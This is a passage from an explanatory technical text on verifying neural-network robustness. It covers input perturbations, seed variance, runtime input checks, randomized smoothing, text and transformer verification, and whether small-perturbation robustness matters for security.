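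The brightness formula allows pixel values below 0 or above 1, which a camera can't record. On the earlier toy classifier with two pixels, darkening both by 0.1 leads to the invalid tie at (0.5, −0.05). If pixels stop at 0, the first tie comes only after darkening by 0.3. Two extra ReLUs per pixel can enforce the valid range, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) equals v when v is between 0 and 1, 0 when v is lower, and 1 when v is higher.

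Camera movement and rotation are harder to encode because pixel values don't change linearly with position or angle. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, simulates a camera moving through a room and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier then checks every combination of pixel values within these ranges, including images the camera would never see, because real pixels change together. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

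Another benchmark places a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generative network slants the digits, and the verifier searches over the generative network's settings. A proof covers every image the generative network can produce within those settings, but real slanted handwriting may look different.

### From one input to the next

A proof for one reference input doesn't extend to other inputs. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a global property that requires a robust radius above some threshold at every input that a person can recognise and the network classifies correctly. No verifier can check this, because nobody has a formula for what a person can recognise. Work on weaker global properties continues, for example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*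 (2026).

In practice, researchers count proofs over a sample of test images. If a verifier proves 54 of 100 randomly chosen images robust, the true share is probably within about 10 percentage points of 54 per cent. This estimate holds only for future images that resemble the sample, and only if the weights stay the same.

Retraining a network with the same data and settings gives it different weights, which can greatly change how many images a verifier can prove robust. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed only in the random seed used for training, and their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, a verifier proved an average of 54.3 out of 100 images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 between networks.

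They also split the 100 images in half to see whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so some of those networks really were easier to prove robust. For the networks that detect frost on Mars, it fell as low as 0.31, at a distance where the networks differed by only about 6 percentage points. That is no more than the chance error we might expect from 50 images, so the weak correlation isn't surprising.

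Le and Cao compare this variation with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points. The comparison is a good reason to test several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements are due to chance. Le and Cao trained their networks in the standard way, and networks trained for robustness may vary less. The verifier also had only five minutes per query, so some of the variation may reflect how hard the networks are to verify.

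### Checking each input in use

A verifier can also check inputs as they arrive. Liu and colleagues noticed that correctly classified inputs usually have larger robust radii than misclassified ones. They therefore reject an input if a fast, incomplete verifier can't prove robustness within a fixed distance of it.

The check used a distance of 0.01 on an MNIST network with 98.62 per cent accuracy. It rejected 3 per cent of correctly classified images, 75 per cent of misclassified ones and 95 to 100 per cent of adversarial examples from three kinds of attack. Each check took about a quarter of a second. At these rates, the check would reject about 104 of the 138 errors in 10,000 ordinary images, along with 296 correct answers. The error rate among accepted images would fall from 1.38 to about 0.36 per cent.

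The check worked less well on a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66 per cent accuracy. The verifier could prove an average radius of only 0.0017 there, both for correctly classified images and for adversarial examples made with a single gradient step of 0.1.

The check can give a guarantee if it covers a distance at least as large as the attacker's change. If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε and the verifier proves robustness within ε of the altered image, the original lies in the verified set. The network therefore gives both images the same class, and the attack has failed. But Liu and colleagues checked a distance of only 0.01 against single-step attacks of 0.05 and 0.1, so their method only filters out suspicious inputs. An attacker who knew about the check could look for misclassified images further from the boundary. Liu and colleagues argue that such images would be hard to find,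 but they did not test an attack designed to find them.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks, but its guarantee is probabilistic. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and returns the class that f is most likely to give. If f gives class A with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives class A everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

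σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy images by d. The probability of A can then fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches the certified distance. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.32.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method runs f on many noisy copies of the image and computes a lower confidence limit for p. At 99.9 per cent confidence, an unlucky sample of noise puts this limit above the true p at most 0.1 per cent of the time. If the limit is valid, no perturbation within the certified distance changes the class, but if it is too high, the certificate may be wrong. The 0.1 per cent is therefore not the share of perturbations that fool the classifier. Over 10,000 images, we should expect at most about ten invalid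 limits.

The method needs only the network's predictions, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how loose a verifier's bounds would be. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. For an image with 150,528 values, that distance allows every value to change at once by only about a third of a grey level. De Palma notes that smoothing is most effective for ℓ2 distances. The certificate applies to g and not to f, so every prediction requires many runs of the network and can be wrong if the random sample is unrepresentative.

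### Text

Sentences consist of discrete words, so a small numerical change to a sentence has no obvious meaning. We can instead list which words may replace each other. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 million billion. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) point out that earlier verifiers either handled only changes that keep a sentence the same length or worked only on older recurrent networks. Inserting a word is harder because it shifts the position of every later word. Their method allows changes in length for decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots.

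Another approach replaces sentences with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. SafeNLP, the sentence benchmark in VNN-COMP, uses two data sets. One contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. As Ladner and colleagues describe, its designers built each query as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the system must recognise.
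2. Create variations with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert every version into 30 numbers with a model called Sentence-BERT.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all the resulting points.
5. Ask whether a small classifier, with 128 hidden ReLUs, gives the correct class everywhere in the box.

The box can contain points that match no sentence. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and three versions of a sentence had the embeddings (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0), which is far from all three. With 30 numbers, a box has more than a billion corners. The 662 counterexamples that the best verifiers found among the 1,080 queries need not correspond to anything a user could type.

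The box can also be too small, because a rephrasing of the sentence may have an embedding outside it. The proof covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which produced the embeddings. A zonotope can follow the diagonal in the example much more closely than a box, although it may still contain points that match no sentence. *NLP Verification* (2024) identifies zonotopes, intervals and randomized smoothing as the three main approaches in earlier work on text.

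### Large language models

Verifying a whole language model is much harder than verifying a small classifier of embeddings. Transformers use attention, which multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. Splitting ReLUs into cases doesn't make such a product linear, and interval arithmetic bounds it loosely. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x·x lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the interval by itself gives −1 to 1.

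*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) identifies these products as a major source of difficulty. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its newer bounds verify many cases that earlier methods could not, and that their advantage in tightness grows with the depth of the network.

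The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 are still tiny, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced the standard layer normalisation with another kind. VGG-16 is much larger, with 138 million parameters, but it doesn't use attention.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to the full GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The aim is to certify that the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the input embeddings change slightly. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, and finding the gradient of every token's logit would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for a smaller set of tokens. The experiment used 50 samples at each distance. For a much smaller model, BERT-tiny, the paper compares its certificates with 2,000 random samples per input and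 a PGD attack, which can expose a false certificate but can't prove that a certificate is correct.

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Bound propagation at that scale would need far more memory than a single GPU has, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin already treat memory as the practical limit for much smaller networks. Even a successful proof would cover only the next token after one prompt. A change from "Yes" to "Certainly" would violate the property without making the reply worse, and a harmful reply could begin with the same token as a harmless one.

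### Does robustness to small changes matter for security?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned the usual perturbation sets. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to invent the fast gradient sign method. They argued that research on defences should start from what a real attacker wants and can do, and that few attackers need their changes to be imperceptible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer can write a new message instead of making tiny changes to an old one.

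An attacker who can choose any input can also look for ordinary mistakes. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the certified-training benchmark at ε = 8/255 misclassifies 43 per cent of unaltered test images. Against this attacker, a less robust but more accurate network could be safer.

The main reply is that robustness to small changes is a precise minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a network that fails against small changes is also vulnerable to that attacker. A precise definition makes claims testable. Athalye and colleagues could refute published defences because each one specified a data set and a distance. By contrast, nobody can define for a verifier the set of all images that a person would recognise as a stop sign.

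This reply is convincing when the attacker controls every pixel and the distance is too small to change the true class. It is weaker for an MNIST network at ε = 0.4, because some of the answers the property requires may be wrong. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who can't make the changes in the perturbation set. The PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues used only changes a real malware writer could make, so a proof of robustness to those changes would have addressed a real threat.
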